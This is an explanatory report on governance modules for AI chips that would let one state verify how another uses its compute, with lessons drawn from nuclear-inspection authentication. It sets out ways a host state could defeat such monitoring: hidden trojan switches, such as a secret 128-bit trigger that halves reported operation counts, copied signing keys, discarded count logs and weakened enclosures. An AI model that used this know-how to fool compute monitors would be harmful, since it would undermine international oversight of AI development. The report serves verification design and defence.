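# Governance modules for AI chips built by the state under inspection

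## Why verification hardware built by the inspected state is hard to trust

A governance module is a proposed security device that a state would attach to each of its AI chips, so that a rival could check how the state uses the chips without seeing its secrets. The module would observe the chip's work, compare it with rules both states had accepted, and send out a signed statement of the result. Much of this hardware does not exist yet. The most developed proposal is called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. Its first report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), calls for devices that are fully open source, auditable and robust against tampering, even by states.

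Even when a module's design is public, the inspected state may be the one that manufactures it. Suppose that the United States and China agree to limit large training runs, the months-long computations that produce the most capable AI models. Engineers from both countries publish a design for a module, and each country manufactures the modules for its own chips. The operator of a data centre in Texas then sends Beijing a signed message that this month's computation stayed below the limit. The signature is genuine, but an American factory made the module that produced it, and Beijing has only American assurances that the factory followed the published design and added nothing. Washington has the same problem with messages from China.

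Letting the rival supply the modules would remove this worry, but Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that a state might plant a fault in such hardware to sabotage the other side's chips. The fault could shut the chips down on a signal or a timer, or it could introduce small, unpredictable errors, much as the Stuxnet malware did to Iran's uranium centrifuges. A state with billions of dollars' worth of chips at stake therefore has a legitimate reason to build the modules itself, whether or not it intends to cheat.

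### Two kinds of confidence

The terms used here come from nuclear arms control, which has had this problem for decades. The host is the state whose facilities and chips the agreement covers. In the case above, it also makes the modules. The inspector is the rival state, or a body acting for it, that relies on data from the modules. Nuclear specialists often call the inspector the "monitor" or "monitoring party". Under a reciprocal agreement, each state is both host and inspector.

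The inspector authenticates equipment to gain confidence that it reports truthfully, and the host certifies the same equipment to gain confidence that it is safe to have in its facilities and leaks no secrets. Brotz's *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, a paper from the American weapons laboratory Sandia, reduces authentication and certification to one test, which is whether the equipment has the functions the parties agreed on and no others. Under a similar, older definition in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the inspector wants to know that the builders assembled the system as designed, that it works as designed, and that it contains no hidden features that would let a false declaration pass. Marleau (2015) presented the terms in *Authentication Issues in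 Zero Knowledge Protocols* at a joint meeting of American and Chinese arms-control scientists in Beijing, so they are not new to China.

Authentication by the inspector and certification by the host interfere with each other. Each party wants to be the last to examine the equipment in private, because whoever had it last could have changed it. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) also notes that the host insists on total confidence that nothing leaks, while the inspector accepts "appropriate" confidence that the readings are true. The paper argues that this imbalance is smaller than it looks, because the host will soon be the inspector on a return visit and because either side can veto a design that fails to satisfy it. Both reasons are relevant to AI chips. But the paper expressly excludes the case of a party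 that is not committed to the agreement, which an inspector of governance modules has to consider.

Brotz also has a useful rule that equipment counts as provided by whichever party last had sole control of it, regardless of how it is labelled. If a host buys an ordinary commercial instrument and stores it until the inspectors arrive, the inspectors must treat it as host-provided.

### From a design to a finished chip

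An AI accelerator, such as an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) or a Google tensor processing unit (TPU), is a chip that very quickly multiplies and adds large tables of numbers, which is most of the computation in training or running an AI model. The guarantee processor, the small central chip in a governance module, would do something much simpler. But it would be made through the same process, and somebody could tamper with it at every stage.

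Engineers write out a chip's specification in a hardware description language such as Verilog or VHDL, which reads much like program code. *HW2VEC* (2021) describes how software then translates this code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them, and then into a layout, the geometric plan of the chip's layers. An insider on the design team, an outside supplier of ready-made circuit blocks, or the vendor of the translation software can add a function at any of these levels. *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (2022) lists all three as points of entry. The software vendor might insert a circuit that appears nowhere in the engineers' code.

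The layout then goes to a factory, or foundry, which makes a set of masks from it. The foundry shines light through these masks, which work like stencils, to print each layer of the circuit onto a silicon wafer. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) describes who could interfere at this stage: someone who intercepts the file on its way, an intruder in the foundry's file storage, or a single employee with access to intermediate files. Layouts consist largely of standard cells, which are ready-drawn gates from a library. If one person swaps a cell for another from the same library, the normal production line will carry the swap into silicon. A malicious foundry can do far more. For example, it can alter the doping, the trace impurities that set how a transistor behaves, without leaving an obvious mark in an image of the chip.

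Chips are tested and packaged after fabrication, and design companies usually contract out all three steps, according to *LLMs and the Future of Chip Design* (2024). Anyone with custody of the chips during testing or packaging could swap a real one for a lookalike.

Finally, someone loads the firmware, the low-level program that the chip runs when it starts, and the secret cryptographic key that the chip signs with. The key makes it possible for the chip to produce attestations, which are signed statements about its identity, software or activity. A host that keeps a copy of the key can forge these statements without altering the chip's circuits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, lists key generation among the problems that arise when the inspector distrusts the designer. Another is that a chip's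 designer normally has the authority to sign firmware updates and could abuse it. The paper's remedy is revocation, a standard procedure for cancelling a key, but this works only for keys that the inspector knows about.

In the commercial world, several companies share the work of designing, making and running chips, and research on chip security generally assumes that at least one of them is honest. Dorschel and colleagues, for example, assume that the design is clean when it leaves the design house. Baker and colleagues instead consider a scenario in which the hardware designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users may all collude because one government coordinates them. Several of the security experts they interviewed said this differs from the threats they usually study.

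A jointly published design removes one source of doubt, because the inspector then knows what the chip should be. Brotz proposes that the inspector also compare the output of every stage with the trusted output of the one before: the netlist against the code, the layout against the netlist, and the finished board against the layout. An inspector who sees only the complete device can still compare it with the original requirements, but Brotz expects that to be harder and less certain. This is why factory access matters. Dorschel and colleagues hold that no practical defence exists against an attacker with essentially unrestricted powers, which roughly describes a state that owns the foundry. But they studied customers who check finished chips under a microscope, whereas an inspector with treaty rights might also have people on the factory floor.

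### Where the host's control begins

How often "built by the host" applies depends on who makes AI chips. Petrie and Aarne described the industry in April 2025. Nvidia had designed most of the accelerators in use, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, had manufactured them. AMD, Google, Amazon and Intel in the United States and Huawei in China had competing designs. Chinese AI firms used weakened chips that complied with American export controls, and probably also rented cloud computing and smuggled chips. Chinese manufacturers were trying to develop processes that could compete with TSMC's. The last part of this account is the most likely to have changed by late 2026.

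In that picture, the United States designed the leading accelerators but depended on Taiwan to fabricate them, and China was working towards doing both at home. Petrie and Aarne, however, consider manufacturing the modules separately and fitting them to existing accelerators, which would let a state make its own modules wherever its accelerators came from. Brotz's rule about sole control further widens the category of modules that count as built by the inspected state. If a foundry in Taiwan fabricates the guarantee processor and an American company then loads the firmware and keys alone in its own building, a Chinese inspector should regard the module as American-built.

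### Trojans and hidden switches

A hardware trojan is a deliberate, concealed change made to a circuit during design or manufacture. It may change what the circuit computes, make it less reliable, or leak secrets through a covert channel. Inspectors are most concerned about trojans that act as a "hidden switch", a term Tolk (2007) used in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* for a feature that lets an adversary control equipment so that it performs correctly in tests and gives altered results in real use. Tolk wrote that performance testing will not detect a hidden switch. The switch may be a hardware trojan in the circuitry or a few lines of firmware.

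Testing is unlikely to find a hidden circuit that only a secret input activates. For example, a module might count the operations its accelerator performs. Someone at the factory could add a small circuit that compares passing data with one secret 128-bit number and, after a match, halves every count the module reports. There are 2<sup>128</sup> such numbers, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, so a tester who tried a billion every second would need about 10<sup>22</sup> years to try them all. The host needs only one attempt, because it knows the number and controls the data that enters the accelerator. It could hide the number in a file of training text. The module would report correct counts until that file arrived, and would then sign the halved counts with its genuine key.

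Extensive testing can give the inspector good reason to think that the module does what the design requires, but almost no reason to think that it does nothing else. *Design for Assurance* (2023) describes how builders of trojans test their own circuits extensively to make sure that they activate only under rare conditions. The same paper points out that no strict line separates a trojan from an ordinary design flaw that is hard to trigger in testing. If the inspector finds a suspicious circuit, the host can therefore call it a mistake, and may be telling the truth. The two sides cannot simply repair the fault either, because a software update cannot remove a circuit from a finished chip.

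Volkswagen's diesel cars contained the best-known hidden switch outside the laboratory, software that recognised an emissions test and cut emissions while the test ran. Petrie and Aarne cite the affair as one of the larger known deceptions of this type and note that dozens of employees took part in the technical work. It can be read as evidence for or against the ability to keep such a switch secret, since those involved hid it for years but it eventually came out.

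### Cheating in secret and cheating openly

What a module has to withstand depends on whether the state cheats covertly or overtly. A covert cheater, as Volkswagen was, breaks the rules only while it expects to escape detection. A state may also cheat overtly, by announcing that it is leaving the agreement or by ignoring it.

Petrie and Aarne argue that if the module only reports, the inspector needs to worry only about covert cheating, since an open breach would already tell the inspector that the state had broken the agreement. They think a state could still covertly assign hundreds of specialists to the task. If the module also enforces the agreement, for instance by refusing to run a forbidden computation, it must also withstand a state that no longer needs to hide its efforts and can assign thousands of experts to defeating it. An inspected state that made the modules itself could prepare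 for this by building in a switch that turns enforcement off. It could then comply fully for years and use the switch when it leaves the agreement. Nothing in its conduct before then would reveal the switch.

Rules also differ in how many modules a cheater has to compromise to break them. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) judge that secretly breaking a rule on AI development would require compromising many chips. For scale, Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model on 16,000 accelerators, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 over 56 days. A few compromised chips would permit some violations of rules on deploying a finished model or adapting it with further training, and a single chip might be enough to smuggle a powerful model out of the protected system.

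Altering a large number of modules is hard for someone who has to open them one at a time. The manufacturer can alter every module at no extra cost by changing the masks, but any module the inspector examines will then contain the change. A host that alters only a handful is less likely to be caught, but a handful of false reports cannot hide a run on thousands of chips. This leaves open whether the inspector can trust a host-built module to verify a cap on the largest training runs, a limit on what a state does with a finished model, or a promise that no copy of the model ever gets out.

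## What a governance module contains

The idea behind FlexHEG came from David "davidad" Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. His original version was more ambitious than the current one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes the original as a device on each chip, free of software bugs and physical weak points, that would automatically apply rules agreed on by several states. The device would report nothing, and no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. The rules would also restrict future rules, so that nobody could later add a reporting requirement.

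The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024) reduced this to two requirements. Nobody should be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the chip, and governments should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. The memo predicted that such devices would make chip registries, location tracking and even human inspections unnecessary. It explicitly left out the security of the assembly chain, including factory inspections. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues worked through the engineering the same month in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024). They accepted that all parties would have to be satisfied with how the supply chain was monitored, and thought random inspections and other measures could achieve this, but gave no details. Their open research questions included how one party could become confident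 that another party's devices work as intended.

The three-part 2025 report commissioned by ARIA widened the definition of FlexHEG in two ways. Users may now send at least some information to others, and enforcement on the chip is optional, so a module that only verifies also counts. The first part explains why Dalrymple and his co-authors gave up the stricter version. A chip cannot detect malicious intent, and nobody can yet define many safety properties of AI models precisely enough for a device to check them. Limiting future rules would require a formal language for rules and a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could ever correct. Some states might also see binding rules as a violation of their sovereignty.

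The remaining reason is that the original version needed nearly flawless devices, and the authors found it implausible that anyone could justify trusting a technology that much before it had been widely used. They concluded that early modules would probably need occasional physical inspections, and therefore a registry of where the chips are. This change helps an inspector of host-built modules, who would have had no occasion to examine them under a scheme without inspections.

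### The processor, its key and the interlock

The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer that shares a secure enclosure with one or more accelerators. Petrie and Aarne want to keep it simple partly so that a company could publish its design without giving away trade secrets. The processor also needs a reliable clock for rules with time limits and a source of random numbers for making keys.

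The module signs with a secret key, called its private key, which should never leave it. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot produce one. If sensors detect an attempt to open the enclosure, the module erases its private key and can no longer sign anything. The inspector needs a reliable list of real modules' public keys. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the production of modules should publish its own list, so that outsiders can compare them. Comparing the lists could expose a key that the host had invented for a nonexistent module, but not a copy that the host had kept of a real module's private key.

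A processor beside the accelerator depends on data from other components, and an attacker could falsify that data in transit. Petrie and Aarne therefore favour an interlock, which is a guarantee processor on the only path for data and instructions into and out of the accelerator. It can record this traffic, encrypt outgoing data and block prohibited traffic. The inspector can then treat the accelerator largely as a black box.

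An interlock has to keep up with the traffic. An Nvidia H100 accelerator moves about 3 terabytes a second to and from its own memory. It exchanges up to 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring accelerators over a link called NVLink, and 128 gigabytes a second over the connection that leads to the wider network. An interlock close to the chip could record more of what the chip does, but it would have to be much faster.

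### How modules recognise one another

A large training run uses thousands of accelerators, and each of them appears to be doing ordinary multiplication. To judge the whole computation, the modules have to establish which accelerators are working together. Petrie and Aarne's procedure for this, encrypted cluster formation, has the following steps:

1. The operator declares which modules will send data to which others.
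2. Each module obtains the public keys of the modules it will send to. It can look them up in a stored list, or ask an outside authority that must also approve the connection.
3. Each module generates a random session key, encrypts it with each recipient's public key, and sends it to them.
4. The recipients decrypt the session key. From then on the sender encrypts all its outgoing data with that key, using AES-GCM, a standard method that also exposes any alteration in transit.

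An accelerator outside the declared group cannot read the data, so the operator cannot secretly add accelerators to the run. If the modules have to contact an outside authority, that authority also learns the size and layout of every cluster before work begins.

To save computation, each module uses the same session key for all its recipients. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that anyone who compromises one module therefore obtains the session keys of every module that sends data to it, and can read those senders' transmissions or forge messages in their names. They suggest that modules occasionally use their private keys to sign a summary of what they have sent, which would make forgery harder.

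### Updates that need k of n signatures

A governance module would store a list of *n* authorised signers and accept new firmware only if at least *k* of them had signed it, rather than relying on the designer's signature alone. The module would compute a hash of the update, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It would then check each signature against the hash, ignoring signers who are not on the list and counting each listed signer at most once.

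If five states are on the list and *k* is four, no state can change the rules alone, and any two can block a change. In an agreement between only the United States and China, both would have to sign, so either could delay the repair of a security flaw. The parties could set a high threshold for replacing the whole firmware and a lower one for adjusting a number within an agreed range. An update can also change the list of signers or the threshold.

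If the module only reports, the host does not have to install updates, because each signed statement identifies the rules used to produce it. Updates have to be mandatory if the module enforces rules, because a host could otherwise avoid a new rule by staying on old firmware. Petrie and Aarne propose a licence that expires, for example after three months, and names the oldest firmware version still allowed. Without a valid licence, the module stops the accelerator. Operators could bring licences in by any channel, so the data centre would not need an internet connection.

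Requiring several signatures prevents one state from changing the firmware by itself after the module leaves the factory, but it does not protect against a manufacturer that has altered the circuit that checks the signatures.

### Counting operations across many accelerators

A cap on training runs would probably limit the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), the arithmetic steps used to train a model. Petrie and Aarne describe how interlocks could count them across a cluster. The operator first turns every accelerator off and on to clear its memory. Each interlock then gives itself a new session number and sets its count to zero.

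From this point, each interlock keeps a log with an entry for each accelerator whose work could have influenced the data it holds. When it sends data, it sends the whole log first. When it receives data, it adds any new entries from the sender's log to its own. If both logs have an entry for the same accelerator, it keeps the higher number.

The table shows this for two accelerators, A and B, next to a simpler scheme in which each keeps only one running total. The numbers come from Petrie and Aarne's example.

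| Step | A's log | B's log | Single running totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 | A has 2,000 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 | B has 2,000 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | B has 3,000 |
| B sends its result back to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A has 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 |

The logs add up to 3,000, which is correct. The running total comes to 5,000 because B's total includes A's first 2,000 operations, and A counts them again when it adds B's total to its own. If two accelerators with equal totals kept exchanging them, both totals would double each time, even if neither did any further work. After ten exchanges the figure would be 512 times too high. Accelerators exchange results constantly during training, so a single total would soon be meaningless.

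Each entry needs about 28 bytes, so a log with separate entries for a million accelerators would take up roughly 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes of data that accelerators typically send one another. The log may lag behind the latest counts elsewhere in the cluster, but it includes all the work that could have affected the data in hand. A possible exception is work whose results an accelerator never sends, such as failed attempts at producing synthetic training data.

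A developer could also try to hide operations by saving a half-trained model and feeding it into a new run as if it were ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne propose that the interlock record a hash of all data from outside. An auditor could later confirm that they had inspected that data, or the rules could require proof that the data had existed for some months. With a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a delay of three months, a developer who wanted to reach 10<sup>27</sup> would need ten runs in sequence, and the waiting alone would take more than two years.

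All of this assumes that each interlock can determine how many operations its accelerator has performed. It could read the accelerator's internal counters, examine the instructions sent to the chip, or estimate the number from power use. The internal counters are part of the accelerator, so an inspector who relies on them has to trust the accelerator as well as the module.

The procedure also assumes that the other modules report truthfully. To make a run ten times over the cap look legal by understating work, the host would have to make at least nine in ten modules report nothing. But a compromised module could do more damage by discarding the log that arrives with its data. It could take a half-trained model from one run and pass it to a second run as newly created, and the unaltered modules in the second run would start counting from almost zero. Aarne and Petrie judge that a state would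 have to compromise many chips to break a rule on AI development, but this depends on also checking where each run's starting data came from. Petrie and colleagues mention that the module itself could fill in the random numbers from which training starts, which might help.

### Four ways to add the module

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to give accelerators these functions.

| Route | Security | Time to deploy |
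|---|---|---|
| Build the module into the accelerator's chip or circuit board | Strongest, because signals inside a chip are hard to reach | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips from frontier development |
| Fit a separate module to existing accelerators | Depends on the enclosure, since an attacker may disconnect the module or falsify its inputs | 2 to 4 years if integration is straightforward |
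| Load new firmware onto processors already in the hardware | Better than software, but open to some physical attacks | 2 to 4 years if integration is straightforward |
| Run checking software on the server | Weakest against a state with physical access | Soonest |

The software route uses trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can sign a record of which programs they ran. The record can show how an operator used a chip, but it cannot stop the operator from running other software. Firmware is harder to replace, because many chips start only with firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature. An attacker can sometimes defeat the signature check by disturbing the chip's voltage during it, although chips can include defences. Outside auditors would also find it hard to confirm what the new firmware does, because it would run on a proprietary chip.

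Petrie and Aarne think the most promising place for a separate module is the network interface controller, which connects a server to the data centre's network. The controller already handles the traffic between servers, and some models encrypt that traffic. Data-centre companies can also replace the controller, and Amazon uses its own in systems built around Nvidia's accelerators. However, the 72 accelerators in an Nvidia NVL72 rack connect to one another over NVLink, which does not go through these controllers. An interlock in the controller would record what the rack exchanges with the rest of the data centre, but checking what happens inside the rack would require another method.

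A module on the accelerator's own chip is the strongest option against tampering, but it may not be the best one for an inspector who distrusts the manufacturer. It is hard to remove, and the factory prints it from the same masks as the accelerator, so the host cannot easily divert accelerators before the module is added. However, the inspector has to examine part of a large proprietary chip. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues preferred a separate chip because it would be easier to audit, especially for a party with little insight into the supply chain. They noted that someone could intercept accelerators before the modules were fitted, unless each accelerator was cryptographically paired with one module and would not run without it.

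### Performance, cost and timetable

An interlock at the network controller would have to encrypt traffic as fast as the network carries it. Petrie and Aarne set a target of 800 gigabits a second, which the fastest controllers already reach. They estimate that encrypting all of an H100's network-bound traffic would take the equivalent of about 0.5% of the chip's computing power, compared with 3% for NVLink traffic and 11% for traffic between the chip and its memory.

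The other demanding task is to check that the accelerator performed the operations the developer declared. The guarantee processor could do this by recomputing a random part of the results. Petrie and Aarne would like it to match one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, although they say less might work. Rechecking a small share of the results is enough to expose large-scale cheating. If the module rechecked one result in 192, chosen unpredictably, and 1,000 results were false, the chance of missing all the false ones would be about half a per cent.

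Even so, 1/192 of an accelerator is a lot of computing power. For the H100, an older and slower chip than Blackwell, it would be about ten trillion simple operations a second. Providing that much power conflicts with the aim of keeping the processor small and simple enough for a suspicious rival to examine completely, so the states might have to accept weaker checks to get a chip that is easier to inspect.

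Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 10 to 40 person-years to design the guarantee processor as a circuit block that others could reuse. They estimate 2 to 10 person-years to adapt existing tamper-evident methods to accelerators, and about 24 for a system that records and checks the operations in a workload. With their other items, the total is roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining the parts into a working product. They expect a major independent effort to cost between $10 million and $100 million. A large AI data centre costs far more than that, so the timetable is the more serious constraint.

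The range of 3.7 to 7.9 years for integrated hardware is the sum of two estimates. Petrie and Aarne guess that a manufacturer would need 1 to 4 years to add the module to its leading designs. They add 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on research by Epoch AI, for the previous generation of chips to stop being useful at the frontier. If a manufacturer started in October 2026, chips with integrated modules would displace older chips between mid-2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted a system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, so they emphasise modules that can be fitted to existing accelerators.

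### Prototypes and funding

In August 2024 Petrie and colleagues reported that work was under way on a proof of concept using off-the-shelf components and open-source hardware and software. Each unit was to cost less than $5,000, most of it for the AI processor. They did not intend the proof of concept to meet the full security requirements. By April 2025, according to Petrie and Aarne, a FlexHEG prototype measured an accelerator's power use at high resolution. Power use is hard to falsify without physical changes and may help to identify the type of workload. Unlike an interlock, however, a power meter does not read the data going in and out of the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne then still listed the interlock, the guarantee processor and a tamper-evident enclosure as future projects.

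Related work had covered parts of the problem. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were using existing trusted execution environments to develop signed records of how a model was trained. The grant-maker Longview Philanthropy mentions an early prototype that estimates a chip's location from how quickly the chip answers messages from servers in known places. The prototype relies on the main processor of the chip's own server being trustworthy, which an inspector could not assume.

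Longview Philanthropy invited proposals for hardware of this kind and planned to distribute $2 million to $10 million. It was also considering a first grant of the same size for a new organisation that would aim to produce working FlexHEG devices within two to three years. Longview recognised that hidden backdoors could be a serious barrier to trust. It did not prioritise direct work on detecting them, but it offered to fund surveys and position papers on the subject. Because this was an invitation to apply, it provides little evidence of what anyone has built.

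Expectations about timing seem to have become more modest. The August 2024 memo rated the individual mechanisms between 2 and 6 on the 1-to-9 scale that engineers often use for a technology's maturity. It set a target of at least 7 for all of them and predicted convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. A later essay for IFP, an American policy institute, by an author of the FlexHEG reports, recommends a three-year programme of about $30 million to reach level 5 or 6, where a prototype works in realistic conditions but is not ready for production.

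### What the inspector must believe

When the Texas operator's message reaches Beijing, a valid signature proves only that someone used a particular private key to sign it. To conclude that the United States kept to the agreement, Beijing would also have to believe the following:

- **The key:** it belongs to a real module, and nobody outside the module has a copy.
- **The circuit:** the chip does what the published design requires and contains no hidden switch. This includes the random number generator, since a host that could predict its output could work out session keys and know which results the module would recheck.
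- **The firmware:** the module is running the version both states approved, and only the agreed number of signatures can change it.
- **The measurements:** no data can reach or leave the accelerator by a path that the module does not monitor, and any readings from inside the accelerator are correct.
- **The enclosure:** nobody has opened it or interfered with the contents without leaving a trace or causing the module to erase its key.
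- **The other modules:** every module that contributed to the count passed on a true and complete log.
- **The rule:** the program measures what the agreement limits, and the developer has not found a way to disguise a forbidden computation as a permitted one.
- **The coverage:** the United States has no large stock of accelerators without modules.

If an American factory made the module, the host could have undermined the first three before any inspector saw the device. It could also have weakened the enclosure, if it made that too. Petrie and Aarne give the example of an enclosure that a state designed to be vulnerable to one particular kind of laser attack, and warn that such weaknesses may be very difficult to rule out with confidence.

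## How nuclear inspectors authenticate equipment supplied by the host

For most nuclear inspections, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, designs, builds and authenticates the equipment itself, and the host then has a chance to certify it. MacArthur and colleagues note that this is relatively simple for material such as waste and spent fuel. Nothing about the material is secret, so both sides can look at the same readings.

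Warheads and the plutonium removed from them are harder to measure this way, because their radiation can reveal the plutonium's isotopic composition and mass, which the host may classify. The host will not let a foreign instrument record such data and then leave the site. If the host builds and keeps the instrument, the secrets are safer, but the inspector has to rely on a machine made by the state under inspection.

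The United States faced this problem in Russia after the Cold War. It was paying for a storage facility at Mayak that would hold up to 50 tons of plutonium from dismantled Russian weapons, and it wanted evidence that the canisters contained weapons plutonium. *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* (Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues, 2001) describes a plan for Russia to build two kinds of instrument. One would check every canister on arrival for plutonium with the isotopic ratio used in weapons. The other would test a sample of the stored canisters, and would also measure the plutonium's mass and confirm that it was metal.

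An information barrier of shielding, electronics and procedures would surround each instrument and reveal only a pass or fail light. The barrier was also meant to keep out signals that could activate a hidden switch. But it would hide most of the evidence that an inspector normally uses to judge whether an instrument works. Geelhood and colleagues remark that if the inspector cannot establish that such an instrument is credible, it would be cheaper to trust the host's declaration about the canisters.

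### The Los Alamos procedure

Both sides want the last private access to the instrument, the host for fear of an added transmitter and the inspector for fear of a changed program. In 2012 MacArthur and colleagues, at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, proposed a procedure that gives each side private access to a different copy:

1. **Joint development.** The two states design the instrument together and cooperate as far as possible in building and testing it. Each keeps an identical reference copy. This addresses both sides' doubts, because either can reject a part that it does not fully understand.
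2. **Host certification.** The host examines several finished copies and certifies all of them. Whichever copy the inspector later picks, the host has already satisfied itself that it will not leak secrets.
3. **Random selection.** The inspector picks one copy for the measurement and at least one other to take home. The remaining copies go into storage under both sides' seals. The host cannot know beforehand which copy the inspector will examine, so altering any of them is risky.
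4. **Examination at home.** The inspector can subject the second copy to any test, including taking it apart and comparing it with the agreed design. This addresses the inspector's doubt about hidden functions.
5. **Joint functional testing.** In the host's facility, both sides check that the chosen copy works. This also addresses the inspector's doubt.
6. **Use.** The two sides measure the warhead or canister with that copy.

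The host is the last to have private access to the copy of the equipment used near the warhead, but the inspector can examine without limit another copy that never goes near it. *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* calls random selection perhaps the most powerful tool available to an inspector. A host that alters every copy will have to give the inspector an altered one to examine, and a host that alters only one can't count on the inspector choosing that copy for the measurement.

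This reasoning holds only if the two chosen copies stay identical. The inspector has to keep track of one copy until the measurement and the other until it reaches home. Keeping track of the first is hard inside a building that the host controls. MacArthur and colleagues therefore expect inspectors to care much more than hosts about seals and enclosures that show tampering. The host also has to protect its certified copies, or it would have to certify them again.

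Functional testing is also difficult. A realistic test object would contain several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium and would have to stay in the host's facility. MacArthur and colleagues find it hard to conceive of a way to put such an object into the instrument without the host knowing which object it is. A host that knew this could make the instrument work correctly just for the test. They suggest using a generator that imitates the detector's electrical pulses, but this would leave the detector untested. They had not studied either method in detail.

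They acknowledge that there has been little practical experience with the other steps. The AVNG, a Russian-built instrument for measuring plutonium, only partly demonstrated joint development. Britain and Norway have also worked on an information barrier to a joint design. Random selection can become cumbersome and expensive, and its practicalities were "not well understood". They also knew of no comprehensive study of which tests a host would allow on site.

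### The inspector's other methods

*Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001), an American task force's report published by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, gives a fuller list of methods for authenticating equipment. These include functional tests with trusted radiation sources; reviews of documents, software and hardware; random selection; seals; surveillance; and agreed procedures. The task force wanted inspectors to apply them throughout an instrument's life. Inspectors might, for example, watch parts of the manufacturing or destroy a few randomly chosen components to see what is inside.

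The table gives some of the report's examples of how an inspector could apply the methods more or less strictly.

| Method | Modest confidence | Medium confidence | Higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional tests | On site, with randomly chosen sources | On site, with a set of radioactive and electronic sources | The same, plus a full test programme at the inspector's own site |
| Comparison with documents | Check that the crucial documents are complete | Also compare selected parts with the finished hardware and software | Compare everything |
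| Random selection | Components, during inspections | Components or whole systems at installation, and again during inspections | Both components and whole systems at installation, and again during inspections |
| Seals and surveillance | Passive seals on instruments and test sources | Also active seals on selected rooms and equipment | Active seals on instruments, sources and rooms, with video of all equipment |

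Kouzes and colleagues warn that carrying out the activities in a column does not by itself produce the stated confidence. Combining methods helps because a host that cheats must defeat all of them. For example, if inspectors seal a cabinet and point a camera at it, the host needs separate ways to defeat the seal and the camera, and both must work at the same time.

Kouzes and colleagues expect cost and time to rise faster than confidence, which can approach 100% but never reach it. The inspector therefore has to decide how much confidence is enough. They would start by listing the ways the host could deceive the instrument, how likely each is, and what the host would lose if caught. They regard the results as sensitive, since a host that does not know all of the inspector's methods has more reason to fear detection. This secrecy is hard to reconcile with their recommendation that both sides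 agree on the procedures in advance. An inspector can resolve part of the conflict by publishing what happens at the host's site and keeping secret what happens to the copies taken home.

*Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* describes a scale for rating the result of an authentication, adapted from an international standard for commercial computer security. Level 0 means that the inspector has no grounds for confidence, for example because the developer supplied no documents and let nobody witness a full test. Level 3 is the preferred level for monitoring equipment. Level 4, the highest that the paper considers affordable, corresponds roughly to the second-strictest of the seven levels in the commercial standard.

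The inspector also needs to check an instrument again after storage or repair. The host could have altered a replacement part, so the inspector would choose the part at random from the spares and take another spare away to examine.

### Why functional tests need complete openness

Like Tolk, Geelhood and colleagues hold that functional tests will miss a hidden switch unless the host is forced to supply the trigger. They found that a trigger might enter the Mayak instruments through ordinary features. An inspector watching the measurement would notice nothing wrong if an operator varied the time between two button presses or the length of a press, or if the host chose a particular bar code or weight for a canister.

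They conclude that authentication requires complete openness about all hardware and software. The host would hand over the program's source code, the exact compiler (the software that turns source code into machine instructions), and directions for using it. The inspector would then build the program independently and require an exact match with both the version the host supplied and the one installed in the instrument. The versions would differ if the host left a hidden function out of the source code, and the inspector might find the function by reading the code if the host included it.

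To check the installed version, the inspector can give the instrument a newly chosen number. The instrument combines this number with the contents of its memory and calculates a hash, the same kind of fingerprint that a governance module would use to check updates. The inspector compares this hash with one calculated from a trusted copy. Because the number is new each time, the instrument cannot replay a stored hash. An altered instrument could still calculate the right hash if it had room for a clean copy of the program, so there is good reason to remove unused memory, as the report also recommends.

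Inspectors benefit from what the host discloses only if they can understand it, so much of the advice is to keep the equipment simple. Geelhood and colleagues prefer an instrument with no operating system, because corruption of something as complex as Windows would be essentially undetectable. They want permanent memory that nobody can rewrite, and unused connections wired so that they cannot carry a signal. They reject hand-wired circuits because tracing every wire would take too long during a joint inspection. Kouzes and colleagues add that an older processor may be better than a newer one with many unnecessary features, even if it makes the instrument perform less well.

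The advice on chips is the most relevant to governance modules. Geelhood and colleagues prefer field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), general-purpose chips that a user configures after manufacture, to application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), whose functions are built in at the factory. An inspector can readily verify the configuration of a properly designed FPGA but may find an ASIC harder to verify. If an instrument contains custom ASICs, Geelhood and colleagues want their schematics, layouts, masks and production-run records.

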